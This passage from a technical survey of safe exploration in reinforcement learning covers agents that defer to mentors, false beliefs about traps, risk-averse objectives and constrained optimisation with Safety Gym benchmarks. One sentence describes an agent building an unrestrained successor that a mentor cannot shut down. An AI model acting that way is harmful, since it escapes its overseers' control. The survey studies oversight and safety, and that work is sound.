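where η is a constant. The weights 1/(*m*(*m* + 1)) add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1. The exact formula averages each term over the last *m* steps, which gives the mentor some chance of staying in control long enough to demonstrate a long plan.

η is a kind of exchange rate, like the weight on information in a combined score, but it converts information into a probability of deferring to the mentor rather than into reward. A badly chosen η makes the agent defer too often or too rarely, but it doesn't make Feared more attractive to the agent.

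Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to its mentor falls to zero, and that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof requires that the agent doesn't plan further and further ahead over time. Mentee starts with limited uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting to learn at a steady rate forever. Once it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict the results of both the mentor's policy and its own, so it would switch to the mentor's if its own were consistently worse.

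This guarantee also starts from the agent's current position, so Mentee could satisfy it from inside a trap. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee could still enter a trap while exploiting if it is wrong about an action.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor, and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on only 6.7% of steps.

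So even a mentor whose only skill is avoiding traps can be useful. However, the comparison didn't include an agent that planned with the same belief but never deferred, so it doesn't show how much of Mentee's advantage came from the mentor and how much from not exploring on its own, which is what Dai asked about.

### Delegating actions that might be traps

Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, adds a mentor to posterior sampling. The agent considers a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor. The mentor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability. The agent proceeds as follows:

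1. It draws a hypothesis from its belief and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on its list. If the mentor might take the action under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent delegates, and the mentor chooses.
3. It updates its belief and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

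In the running example, an ordinary posterior-sampling agent takes Feared whenever it draws the hypothesis that Feared is good. Kosoy's agent delegates to the mentor instead, because it still considers it possible that Feared is a trap, and the mentor would never enter a trap. If the mentor takes Feared, the agent knows that Feared is safe. If the mentor keeps choosing something else, the agent becomes more certain that Feared is bad. For example, if the mentor would take Feared one time in five when it is good, ten delegations in which the mentor doesn't take it lower the agent's probability that Feared is good from 1% to about 0.1%.

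Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy from the start of the run, so the full loss from falling into a trap counts as regret. With a horizon of *h* steps, total regret grows at most in proportion to *h*^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly in proportion to *h*^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the limit on regret rises eightfold and the number of delegations about doubles.

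Dropping hypotheses leaves a small risk that the agent will drop a correct hypothesis that an action is a trap, and then take the action without asking the mentor. The method also applies only to environments with a finite number of states. The agent learns which actions are safe in each state, and in a more complex world it might never see the same state twice.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

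In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that may face a new situation at every step. The agent never sees rewards and learns only from a mentor's answers. It tries to avoid catastrophe over the whole run about as well as the mentor would. They assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

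This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks its mentor on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use an answer about one section to learn about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks so rarely that it must guess in most sections. It chooses the risky action about half a million times. If each of these errors has a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a four in a million chance of avoiding one throughout.

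The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes are never catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following and uses these weights to propose an action. It asks the mentor at random times and uses the answers to correct the weights. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor answered with the proposed action. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the familiarity check limits the harm from each. As the run gets longer, the additional risk of catastrophe over the whole run and the share of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero.

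A year later, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, showed that essentially the same approach also achieves high reward. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and acts separately. If the agent enters a trap that the mentor avoids, it accumulates regret on every later step, which it would not under the guarantee for Mentee.

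Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the length of the run, but sometimes only slightly. For a run of *T* steps, the upper limits on both are roughly proportional to *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. The agent also needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. Because the agent learns nothing from its own rewards, it can't discover that it could do better than the mentor.

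### Using pessimism to decide when to ask

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, have the agent decide when to ask by using its own estimate of future reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number. As the agent keeps receiving good rewards in familiar situations, it becomes confident that they will continue. In a new kind of situation, it can't rule out a reward of −*L* on every step from then on. If it gives this possibility a probability *q*, it expects a value of at most

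$$1 - (L+1)\,q$$

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects is −1 or lower. When *L* is 1,999, a *q* of one in a thousand is enough to make it hand over control.

The safety proof is like the Try Everything argument in reverse. The agent has to consider a world that becomes hell as soon as some new event occurs, rather than one that becomes heaven after one more attempt. Its prior gives more weight to such a world if a short computer program can recognize the event. If *L* is large enough, the agent's own policy will never cause the event before a mentor has done so, even if nobody has told the agent that the event is bad. An event whose shortest program is ten bits longer needs an *L* about a thousand times as large.

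The agent also defers to its mentors at random moments, less and less often, to learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, measured from its current position, the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor on all but a shrinking share of steps. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) described an earlier agent that also avoided unprecedented events while matching its mentor, but gave no limit on how long matching the mentor would take.

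This safety limits useful novelty. The agent can't distinguish good new events from bad ones, so it may never achieve a result beyond its mentors. No computer can run the exact method, since the agent considers every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether a practical version can balance performance and safety.

### What a question is worth

These guarantees limit how often the agent asks, but they don't convert questions into units of reward. Plaut and colleagues (2025) count questions separately from regret because it is unclear how to trade one against the other. When it is known how much reward the agent loses by asking, the agent can decide whether to ask by comparing that loss with the value of the information.

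Suppose asking a mentor lowers the agent's utility by 20 and reveals the truth about Feared. The answer is worth 0.9 per later step, the same as learning it by trying Feared, so asking is worthwhile if the agent can use the answer for more than about 22 steps. Trying Feared is worthwhile only if the agent can use the result for more than 1,110 steps, even in the reversible version. The threshold for asking is the same in both versions, even if the possible loss is a million, because the agent doesn't have to try Feared to get the answer.

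If the agent can use the answer for a hundred steps, the answer adds 90 to its expected utility and asking subtracts 20, for an expected net gain of 70. This assumes that the mentor is always right. If the mentor instead recognizes every good Feared but mistakes a bad one for a good one 1% of the time, about half of its recommendations to take Feared will be wrong, because bad cases are so much more common. In the irreversible version, each such error loses the agent 1,000 immediately and another 1,000 in missed rewards from Safe, so the expected net gain falls to about 50. If the mentor mistakes more than about 3.5% of bad cases for good ones, asking and following the advice is worse than not asking.

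Practical agents have to learn when asking for help is worthwhile. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, in which an agent decides when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert whose help carries a penalty. The agent first interacts with the experts after training, in environments that differ from those it trained in.

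*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests language-model agents on software and database tasks that each lack three to five necessary pieces of information. The agents discover the gaps only as they work, and each gap needs its own question. The score rewards finding the gaps but penalizes unnecessary questions, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Training on a reward based on this score made the agents' questions more complete and more precise, and the agents finished more tasks. This shows that training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask, although the benchmark tests missing information rather than irreversible harm.

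### What the mentor has to be able to do

A mentor who chooses the agent's action only has to know a safe one, and does not have to recognize every danger. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast their method with one in which a human overseer blocks catastrophic actions, which works only if the overseer can identify them. Cohen and colleagues argue that in a complex environment, a mentor may never perform some very dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if the mentor doesn't realize it is dangerous. But they prefer blocking when the overseer can reliably foresee the danger, because blocking interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

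How good the mentor has to be depends on what the agent is supposed to achieve. Mentee is designed only to do as well as its mentor, so a mentor who chooses safe actions at random is acceptable, and the agent may improve on it. Kosoy's method guarantees nearly the best possible reward, so the mentor must also sometimes take the best action. Before using any of these methods, someone must find a mentor who can be trusted with the task, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. Plaut and colleagues (2024) say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to use AI there.

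The mentor must also cope with situations that the agent has created. A person who would never have got into a situation may not know a safe way out of it, and Ebtekar and Cohen consider it an open question how well mentors can avoid bad events after taking over from another policy. A mentor might also take control too late. If the agent has already built a successor without the same restraints, the mentor may be able to shut down the agent but not the successor.

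## When the belief that an action is disastrous is false

Without a mentor, an agent that avoids Feared can't discover that Feared is good. Suppose that Feared actually yields 100 in the reversible version of the running example. An agent with fewer than 1,110 later steps never tries it. The agent takes Safe, which yields 10, so its regret is 90 per step, or 90,000 over a thousand steps. It can't detect this loss, because Safe yields 10 regardless of what Feared would have yielded.

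### Bad luck and bad beliefs

Whether the agent has made a mistake depends on where its 1% came from. Suppose a hundred agents each face a separate problem of this kind for a hundred steps. If 1% is accurate, Feared is good for about one of them. That agent loses 9,000 if all hundred avoid Feared, but if they all try it once, the other 99 lose 1,010 each, or nearly 100,000 in total. So avoiding Feared is the right policy, and the one agent that loses by it has only been unlucky.

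Now suppose that Feared is good for 20 of the hundred agents, although every agent still believes its chance of being good is 1%. Avoiding it loses 180,000 in total, while trying it once would lose 80,800. The false belief lowers each agent's expected total by 992.

An agent can't use its own experience to tell these two situations apart, because it receives a hundred rewards of 10 in both. Someone who compared many such beliefs with the actual results could see the difference, but only if some agents had tried the action.

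### The hot stove effect

A false fear can also come from the agent's own experience. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against actions that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. They called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one.

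For example, suppose an agent tries the earlier action that pays 100 half the time and −50 otherwise, which is better than Safe on average. After that first try, it always takes whichever action has the higher average so far. If the first result is −50, the agent never tries the action again. If the first result is 100, the agent continues, but it stops for good if a bad run pulls the average below 10. About three-quarters of such agents eventually settle on Safe. An agent that overrates the action corrects its estimate by continuing to take it, but one that underrates the action gets no more data to do so.

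The bias remains even if the learner only cuts back on an action instead of dropping it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyzes a learner who samples an action *k* times. The learner then takes *h* more samples if the average so far is positive and only *l* more if it isn't. The payoffs have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The expected value of the final average is

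$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

If each learner takes two samples, then ten more when their average is positive or one more when it is negative, and the standard deviation is 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average. This happens because bad early results keep more weight in the final average than good ones. If the first two samples average 1, ten more reduce the expected final average to 1/6. If the first two average −1, one more raises it only to −2/3.

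*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proved a similar result for experiments in general. If a clinical trial assigns more patients to treatments that do well early on, the average observed effect of each treatment tends to be too low.

Both results concern plain averages. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, which allow for how little data they have, and finds that their beliefs are correct on average. If a learner could predict that its belief would rise or fall, it would already have changed that belief. But when beliefs and payoffs are normally distributed and learners take more samples of what looks good, more than half of them end up with a belief below their prior mean. The average stays correct because the minority with beliefs above the prior mean are further from it.

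In the running example, the imbalance is reversed. An agent that never tries Feared expects −989 from it. In 99% of cases its true value is −1,000, so the agent overrates Feared by 11, and in the other 1% the agent underrates it by 1,089. These errors average to zero. An agent with a sound prior can therefore still make large mistakes about actions it never tries, but they are appropriately rare.

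People may show the same bias, though the evidence is mixed. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons, whose payoffs they had to learn from the results. One button always paid 3 points. The other paid 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, an average of 3.2. The students pressed the better button only 48% of the time, and six of them pressed it at most twice. In an earlier study with the same payoffs, participants chose the better option 63% of the time.

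In another of Fujikawa's tasks, the risky button paid 32 points one time in ten, which again averages 3.2. Students chose it 22% of the time. There is an 81% chance that the first two presses both pay nothing, and Fujikawa notes that two zeros can be enough to stop someone from trying the button again. But people who rely on small samples tend to neglect rare outcomes, which would also lead them to avoid this button. The first task is better evidence because its rare outcome was the bad one, so neglecting it should have made the risky button more popular.

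Denrell and March found that learners take up risky and new activities more often when they adapt more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory. But such learners also stay longer with actions that really are bad. An agent that partly forgot a loss of 1,000 from Feared would be more likely to try Feared again.

### A Bayesian agent that rightly stops exploring

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a Bayesian agent should explore at first and later stop permanently, even though it might be missing higher rewards. One action always yields a reward of 1/2. The other yields 0 before some unknown step *i* and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never yielding a reward, and 1/(2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)) to each starting step *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9, and they scale values so that a reward of 1 on every step has a value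 of 1.

There is a 1/4 chance that the second action pays from the start. If the agent tries it on step 0 and goes back to the first action after a failure, the expected value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

This is better than the 0.5 it would get by never exploring, so it should explore.

Suppose instead that the agent tries the second action on step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Even if the action were certain to pay on the next try in all the remaining cases, that try would be worth at most

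$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore never tries the action again. By the same calculation, any failure from step 8 onwards is enough to end exploration.

If the action starts to yield reward on step 150, the agent gets half of what it could have had on every later step. But its belief was reasonable, since it had assigned a probability of less than 1% to the action ever doing so. An agent guaranteed to eventually do well in every computable environment would have to keep trying the action, and this requirement leads such agents into traps.

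### Priors that freeze an agent

The agent in that example explores before it stops, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a Bayes-optimal agent with a bad prior may never explore. They studied AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1. Its prior gives every computable environment some probability, but a designer can choose how much.

They start with any policy a computer could carry out, such as always taking the same action. They then build a *dogmatic prior* for it in three steps:

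1. Take an ordinary prior over all computable environments.
2. Add an environment that behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation. They call this outcome hell.
3. Give the threatening environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

While the agent obeys, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. The agent still assigns the threat probability 1/(1 + ε). Deviating is worth 0 if the threat is real and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore keeps obeying as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

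If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure of the threat and expects at most 0.0099 from any deviation. It would stay with a policy it expects to be worth 0.02, even if another action would give a reward of 1 on every step. In another example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, although guessing at random would get half right.

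A long horizon usually gives an agent more reason to explore, but here it also makes the threat worse, because the agent has more future reward to lose. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict sequences if it cares only about the next reward, because the threat of hell then can't deter it. Bayes-optimal agents whose horizons grow without limit also learn to act optimally in a class of environments where they can recover from every mistake.

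The dogmatic prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter call it unnatural. Such a prior favors environments that a short program can describe, so the threat gets a high probability only if the programming language can describe it in an unusually short program. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural programming language for this purpose. Requiring that programs translate easily into some reference language would still leave someone to choose the reference language.

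The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own belief recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem and suggests Thompson sampling as one way to reduce it, but an agent that used Thompson sampling would still take the action Feared on 1% of steps. Leike and Hutter make a similar criticism of BayesExp, which has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

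### Errors in learned uncertainty

Most practical agents have no explicit prior. They estimate action values with a neural network, and designers need a way to judge how wrong each estimate might be. The usual method is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. If their estimates for an action differ widely, the agent treats the value as uncertain.

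Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) report in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* that disagreement within an ensemble correlates well with the true errors. But they note that training many large networks takes a lot of computation and memory, and that the theory explaining ensembles in ordinary prediction doesn't cover *temporal-difference learning*, the usual way to train value networks. There, a network learns to match each reward plus its own estimate of what comes next, so its errors affect its training targets. Their own method, which adapts random network distillation to value estimates, performed about as well as large ensembles on tests where an agent had to decline tasks it couldn't do.

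Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, also found that an ensemble can be confident where its predictions are wrong. In a simple test with one input, this happened in the gaps between clusters of training data. They then removed the middle third of the data along one input from each of eight standard prediction datasets. The ensemble's disagreement had an average correlation of only 0.304 with its error, ranging from 0.005 to 0.617 across datasets. They measured error against a network trained on all the data, so these figures are approximate.

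Adding a fixed random function to each network, chosen to vary strongly between data points, improved the result in one respect. The network learns to cancel this function where it has data, and what remains elsewhere shows up as uncertainty. This method rated a badly predicted point in the gap as more uncertain than a familiar point with probability 0.844, compared with 0.734 for the ensemble. But the correlation between uncertainty and error fell to 0.176. A change that helps a network recognize unfamiliar inputs can therefore also make it worse at estimating its error on them.

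Diaz-Bone and colleagues studied value estimates in a simulated task where an agent balances a pole on a cart. With standard temporal-difference learning, the networks were about equally uncertain in states the agent visited often and states it rarely visited. When the researchers trained separate networks for the reward and for the uncertainty, uncertainty fell in the familiar states and stayed high elsewhere. The value estimates were still poor in parts of the unfamiliar region.

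Models that predict what the environment will do next have a similar weakness. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) trained an ensemble of such models on expert demonstrations and found that their disagreement generally rose with their prediction error near those demonstrations. Further away, the relationship was weaker, and more disagreement did not always mean more error. The paper therefore uses disagreement to rank which experiences to collect next, without treating it as an accurate measure of error.

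This matters for Feared because an agent that avoids an action has no data on it. The value of trying Feared comes entirely from the 1% chance of a reward of 100. If a network is too confident in its low estimate, this chance disappears from the calculation, and the agent avoids Feared no matter how many steps remain. Too little confidence would make the agent try Feared too soon. Ranking actions by uncertainty isn't enough to avoid either error, because the decision depends on whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%.

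Some training methods also lower value estimates deliberately, because networks otherwise tend to overestimate the value of the chosen actions. One common method trains two networks and uses the lower estimate. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) warns that an agent explores too little if it always takes the action with the highest such estimate. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two actions of similar value. A penalty for uncertainty leaves the estimate for the worse action correct but makes the estimate for the better one 0.4 too low, so the agent prefers the worse action.

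In the running example, subtracting one standard deviation from each estimate would lower Mild's score from 8 to 3, so the agent would avoid even the harmless experiment.

Estimates can also be too low unintentionally. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found that agents with smaller policy networks had lower value estimates, varied their actions less and collected worse data. The paper attributes most of their poor performance to this. As in the hot stove effect, low estimates can persist because they keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct them.

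### Can safer evidence rule out false traps?

In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel argues that a false belief that an action is disastrous will rarely last in practice. An agent that understands some of how the world works can usually find evidence about the action in a safer way. It can learn what detonating a full nuclear arsenal would do from small tests in uninhabited areas and from models. If a powerful particle accelerator might destroy the universe, the physical law responsible would presumably also have effects at lower energies. The false belief causes lasting trouble only if trying the action is the only way to learn whether it is disastrous.

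Suppose that in the running example the agent can test a safer, small version of Feared, which yields −10 if Feared is bad and 1 if it is good. The expected loss compared with taking Safe is about 20, and the test reveals as much as the full action. The test is therefore worthwhile with 23 later steps, whereas the full action needs more than 1,110. In the irreversible version, the test can also be worthwhile, provided that a loss of 10 doesn't end the run. However, it is hard to know whether the small version predicts the full one, since a drug that is harmless in a tiny dose, for example, may be deadly in a full dose.

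Appel's second argument is that an arbitrary fear depends on a complicated hypothesis. To believe that one particular action brings disaster, when nothing else suggests it, an agent has to add a special law to its account of the world. In a prior that favors short programs, each extra bit halves the probability, so an account with a special law that adds 20 bits starts out about a million times less likely than the same account without it.

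This is a good reason to expect that a sensible prior won't give the agent many strong fears without evidence. But it assumes a language in which special exceptions take many bits to write, and the dogmatic prior comes from a language in which one such exception is short. Even an unlikely disaster may deter the agent if the possible loss is large. A one in a million chance of losing a billion lowers an action's expected reward by 1,000. As a further safeguard, Appel suggests that the agent defer to a human when it suspects a trap early on.

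### Whether something is a trap depends on the hypotheses

In a comment on the essay, Kosoy considered traps a bigger problem than Appel did. Some simple hypotheses predict everything correctly until a critical moment, then switch to predictions that manipulate the agent. Kosoy calls this problem *acausal attack*. The agent can't rule out these hypotheses beforehand, because until then they fit the evidence as well as the truth does. At each such moment the agent faces an irreversible decision, and earlier, safer observations don't help it decide. Kosoy proposes that the agent delegate the decision to a mentor at exactly that point.

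Kosoy's other objection is that what counts as a trap depends on how we divide up the agent's uncertainty. Suppose action *a* leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, and action *b* leads to each with probability 50%. If we treat this as a single environment with random outcomes, *a* is the better choice, and an agent that takes it has followed the best policy even if it ends up in hell.

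We can also describe the same situation as a mixture of environments in which every outcome is fixed in advance. If the two outcomes are independent, there is a 15% chance that the agent is in an environment where *a* leads to hell and *b* to heaven. In that environment, *a* is a trap and the agent has chosen wrongly. But the agent's overall probabilities are the same in both descriptions, and so is its best action.

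Kosoy gives the example of a policy that gambles on quantum events. The policy may be optimal if those events are truly random, but if a deeper theory could predict them, someone who knew the theory might see that the policy is certain to destroy most of what the agent could have achieved. Kosoy concludes that it probably makes no sense to ask for an agent that handles every trap. A designer can more sensibly aim for an agent that acts optimally given the designer's current beliefs.

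In the irreversible version of the running example, we can describe Feared as a lottery with a 1% chance of winning, or as an action that is either good or bad without the agent knowing which. An agent that refuses Feared has lost nothing under the first description and has a 1% chance of having been wrong under the second. It should refuse in both cases, which supports judging a fear by the evidence for it instead of by how things turned out.

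Despite this argument, an agent can still be defective if its beliefs differ from its designer's for no good reason. Suppose the designer has good evidence that Feared has a 20% chance of being good, but the agent's prior probability is 1%. The agent can act optimally by its own prior and still be defective by Kosoy's standard. Changing the description can't fix this, because the agent's overall probabilities are wrong.

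### An environment that punishes exploration

Even when an agent tests a false fear, the test may confirm it. In Troll Bridge, for example, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses in order to explore. Suppose the agent at first thinks crossing is worth 0.4 on average, compared with 0.5 for staying put. It will cross only if the value of what it would learn is at least 0.1. If it crosses for that reason, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent lowers its estimate and has even less reason to cross again. The belief that crossing is worse than staying put would have been false for an agent that crossed simply because it expected to do well, but all of this agent's evidence supports it.

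Appel first thought that Thompson sampling might be the only method with no exploratory behavior for a troll to target, because the agent always takes the best action in the world it has drawn. A commenter replied that the draw is random. Appel then agreed that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses even though it ranks another action higher overall.

Appel compares exploration to a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers assign a treatment at random to separate its effects from the reasons for choosing it. The troll makes the result of crossing depend on the agent's reasons for crossing, so exploration no longer shows what would normally happen if the agent crossed. Appel therefore doesn't think we should expect any agent to do well in this case.

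## Risk aversion and hard safety limits

In the reversible version of the running example, an agent that maximizes expected reward accepts a 99% chance of losing 1,000 if the run is long enough. A designer who finds this unacceptable can keep the single scale but give more weight to bad outcomes, or leave the scale alone and add a separate limit on harm.

### Averaging only the worst outcomes

A common risk-averse objective is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. Write *q*(*u*) for the level that the total reward of a run falls to or below with probability *u*. The CVaR at level α is the average of *q* from 0 to α:

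$$C(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q(u)\,du$$

At α = 1 this is the ordinary expected reward. At α = 0.05 the agent judges each plan by the average of its worst 5% of runs.

In the running example, suppose an agent at the 5% level considers trying Mild once and then keeping the better of Mild and Safe. In the worst 5% of cases, Mild yields −2.3 on average, about 12 less than Safe. The agent then goes back to Safe and gains nothing on later steps, so the plan looks worse than always taking Safe, however long the run. Feared yields −1,000 in all of the worst 5% of cases, so trying it looks even worse, and the agent never tries Mild or Feared.

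The table shows how many later steps the agent needs before it will try each action in the reversible version, with Safe as the only alternative.

| Share of outcomes averaged | Mild | Feared |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (expected reward) | 2 | more than 1,110 |
| 90% | 6 | never |
| 80% | 20 | never |
| 65% | never | never |
| 5% | never | never |

A level of 80% or 90% gives sensible results here, but only because Mild has a 66% chance of being worse than Safe and Feared has a 99% chance. When the alternative's payoff is certain, the agent refuses any experiment that has at least an α chance of turning out worse, even if it would lose almost nothing. If the bad result from Feared were −1 instead of −1,000, an agent at the 90% level would still never try it. An agent cautious enough for most people to call it risk-averse would therefore also avoid most of the exploration that is harmless.

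### Risk-averse planning over beliefs

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) combines this objective with planning over beliefs. Its example is an automated taxi that doesn't know how busy the roads are today and can also be unlucky with traffic lights. A very long journey usually results from busy roads and bad luck together, so the taxi has to guard against both its uncertainty about traffic and chance.

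They use the fact that CVaR at level α equals the expected reward against an adversary that can make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely. At the 5% level, the adversary can make an outcome 20 times as likely, so it can turn a 5% chance into a certainty. The planning problem becomes a game in which, after each of the agent's actions, the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible result by some factor. The product of these factors along any course of events can't exceed 1/α. Within this limit, the adversary can make a bad environment, bad luck, or both more likely.

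Rigter and colleagues search this game with a version of BAMCP, the tree search described earlier, and compare it with the original, which maximizes expected reward. In one test, a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds, without knowing its chance of winning. In the other, a driving task, the agent doesn't know how long each type of road takes to drive. The table gives average results over 2,000 runs.

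| Agent maximizes | Betting: all runs | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: worst 3% | Driving: all runs | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0 | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Worst 20% | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| Worst 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

In the driving task, the most cautious agent earns about 40% less reward on average but does four times as well in its worst runs. In the betting game, it ends with the 10 it started with. Its prior gives the first bet a 1 in 11 chance of losing, which is more than 3%. The worst 3% of runs would therefore all begin with a loss, so even a bet of 1 looks bad. The agent never finds out that the game is usually very favorable, just as an agent at the 5% level never tries Mild.

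The search also takes more computation than BAMCP, especially in the driving task, where it took 256 seconds per run, compared with 74 for BAMCP. It has to recompute the belief at each new point in the tree, which rules out complex priors.

### A limit with a price that adjusts itself

The other approach measures harm separately from reward. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent receives a reward and a harm signal at each step, and solves

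$$\text{maximize } J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where *J*ᵣ is the expected total reward of policy π, *J*_c is its expected total harm, and *d* is a limit that someone chooses. Algorithms commonly solve this with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$$

The algorithm raises λ while the agent causes more harm than the limit allows, and lowers it while the agent causes less. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The multiplier λ is thus an exchange rate between harm and reward that the algorithm finds, whereas a designer sets the weight of an exploration bonus by hand.

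Suppose that in the reversible version of the running example, a bad result from Feared yields a reward of 0 instead of −1,000 and counts as one unit of harm. Trying Feared on the first of a hundred steps now adds about 80 to expected reward, with a 99% chance of harm, so the agent tries it if λ is below about 81. If the limit is 0.01 units of harm per run, λ settles at about 81, where the agent is indifferent between trying Feared and avoiding it, and it tries Feared in about 1% of runs. If each run has a thousand steps, λ settles at about 899, and the agent still tries Feared in about 1% of runs.

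With a fixed penalty of 1,000, the agent would never take Feared in either run, but would always take it if it had more than 1,110 later steps. A limit keeps harm the same however much reward is at stake. It also doesn't restrict Mild, which causes no harm. But the agent causes as much harm as the limit allows whenever doing so increases its reward.

### The case for constraints in Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, argued that constraints should be the standard way to specify safety. A designer can't tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns dangerous behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A fixed penalty also fails to limit harm during training. The paper objected to CVaR and other risk measures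 on total reward because they mix task performance with safety.

They also expected a separate measure of harm to be easier to reuse. Hitting a person is bad whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be little use for the next. Critics replied that people could specify harm as badly as reward, so constraints would only move the problem from the reward to the measure of harm. Ray and colleagues answered that an agent can learn a measure of harm from human judgments, just as it can learn a reward.

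Their benchmark has 18 constrained environments, in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They compared PPO and TRPO, two policy-gradient methods that ignored harm, with versions of both that used a multiplier, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which computes its penalty from scratch at each update. The figures below are relative to PPO.

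| Method | Final reward | Final harm above the limit | Harm per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

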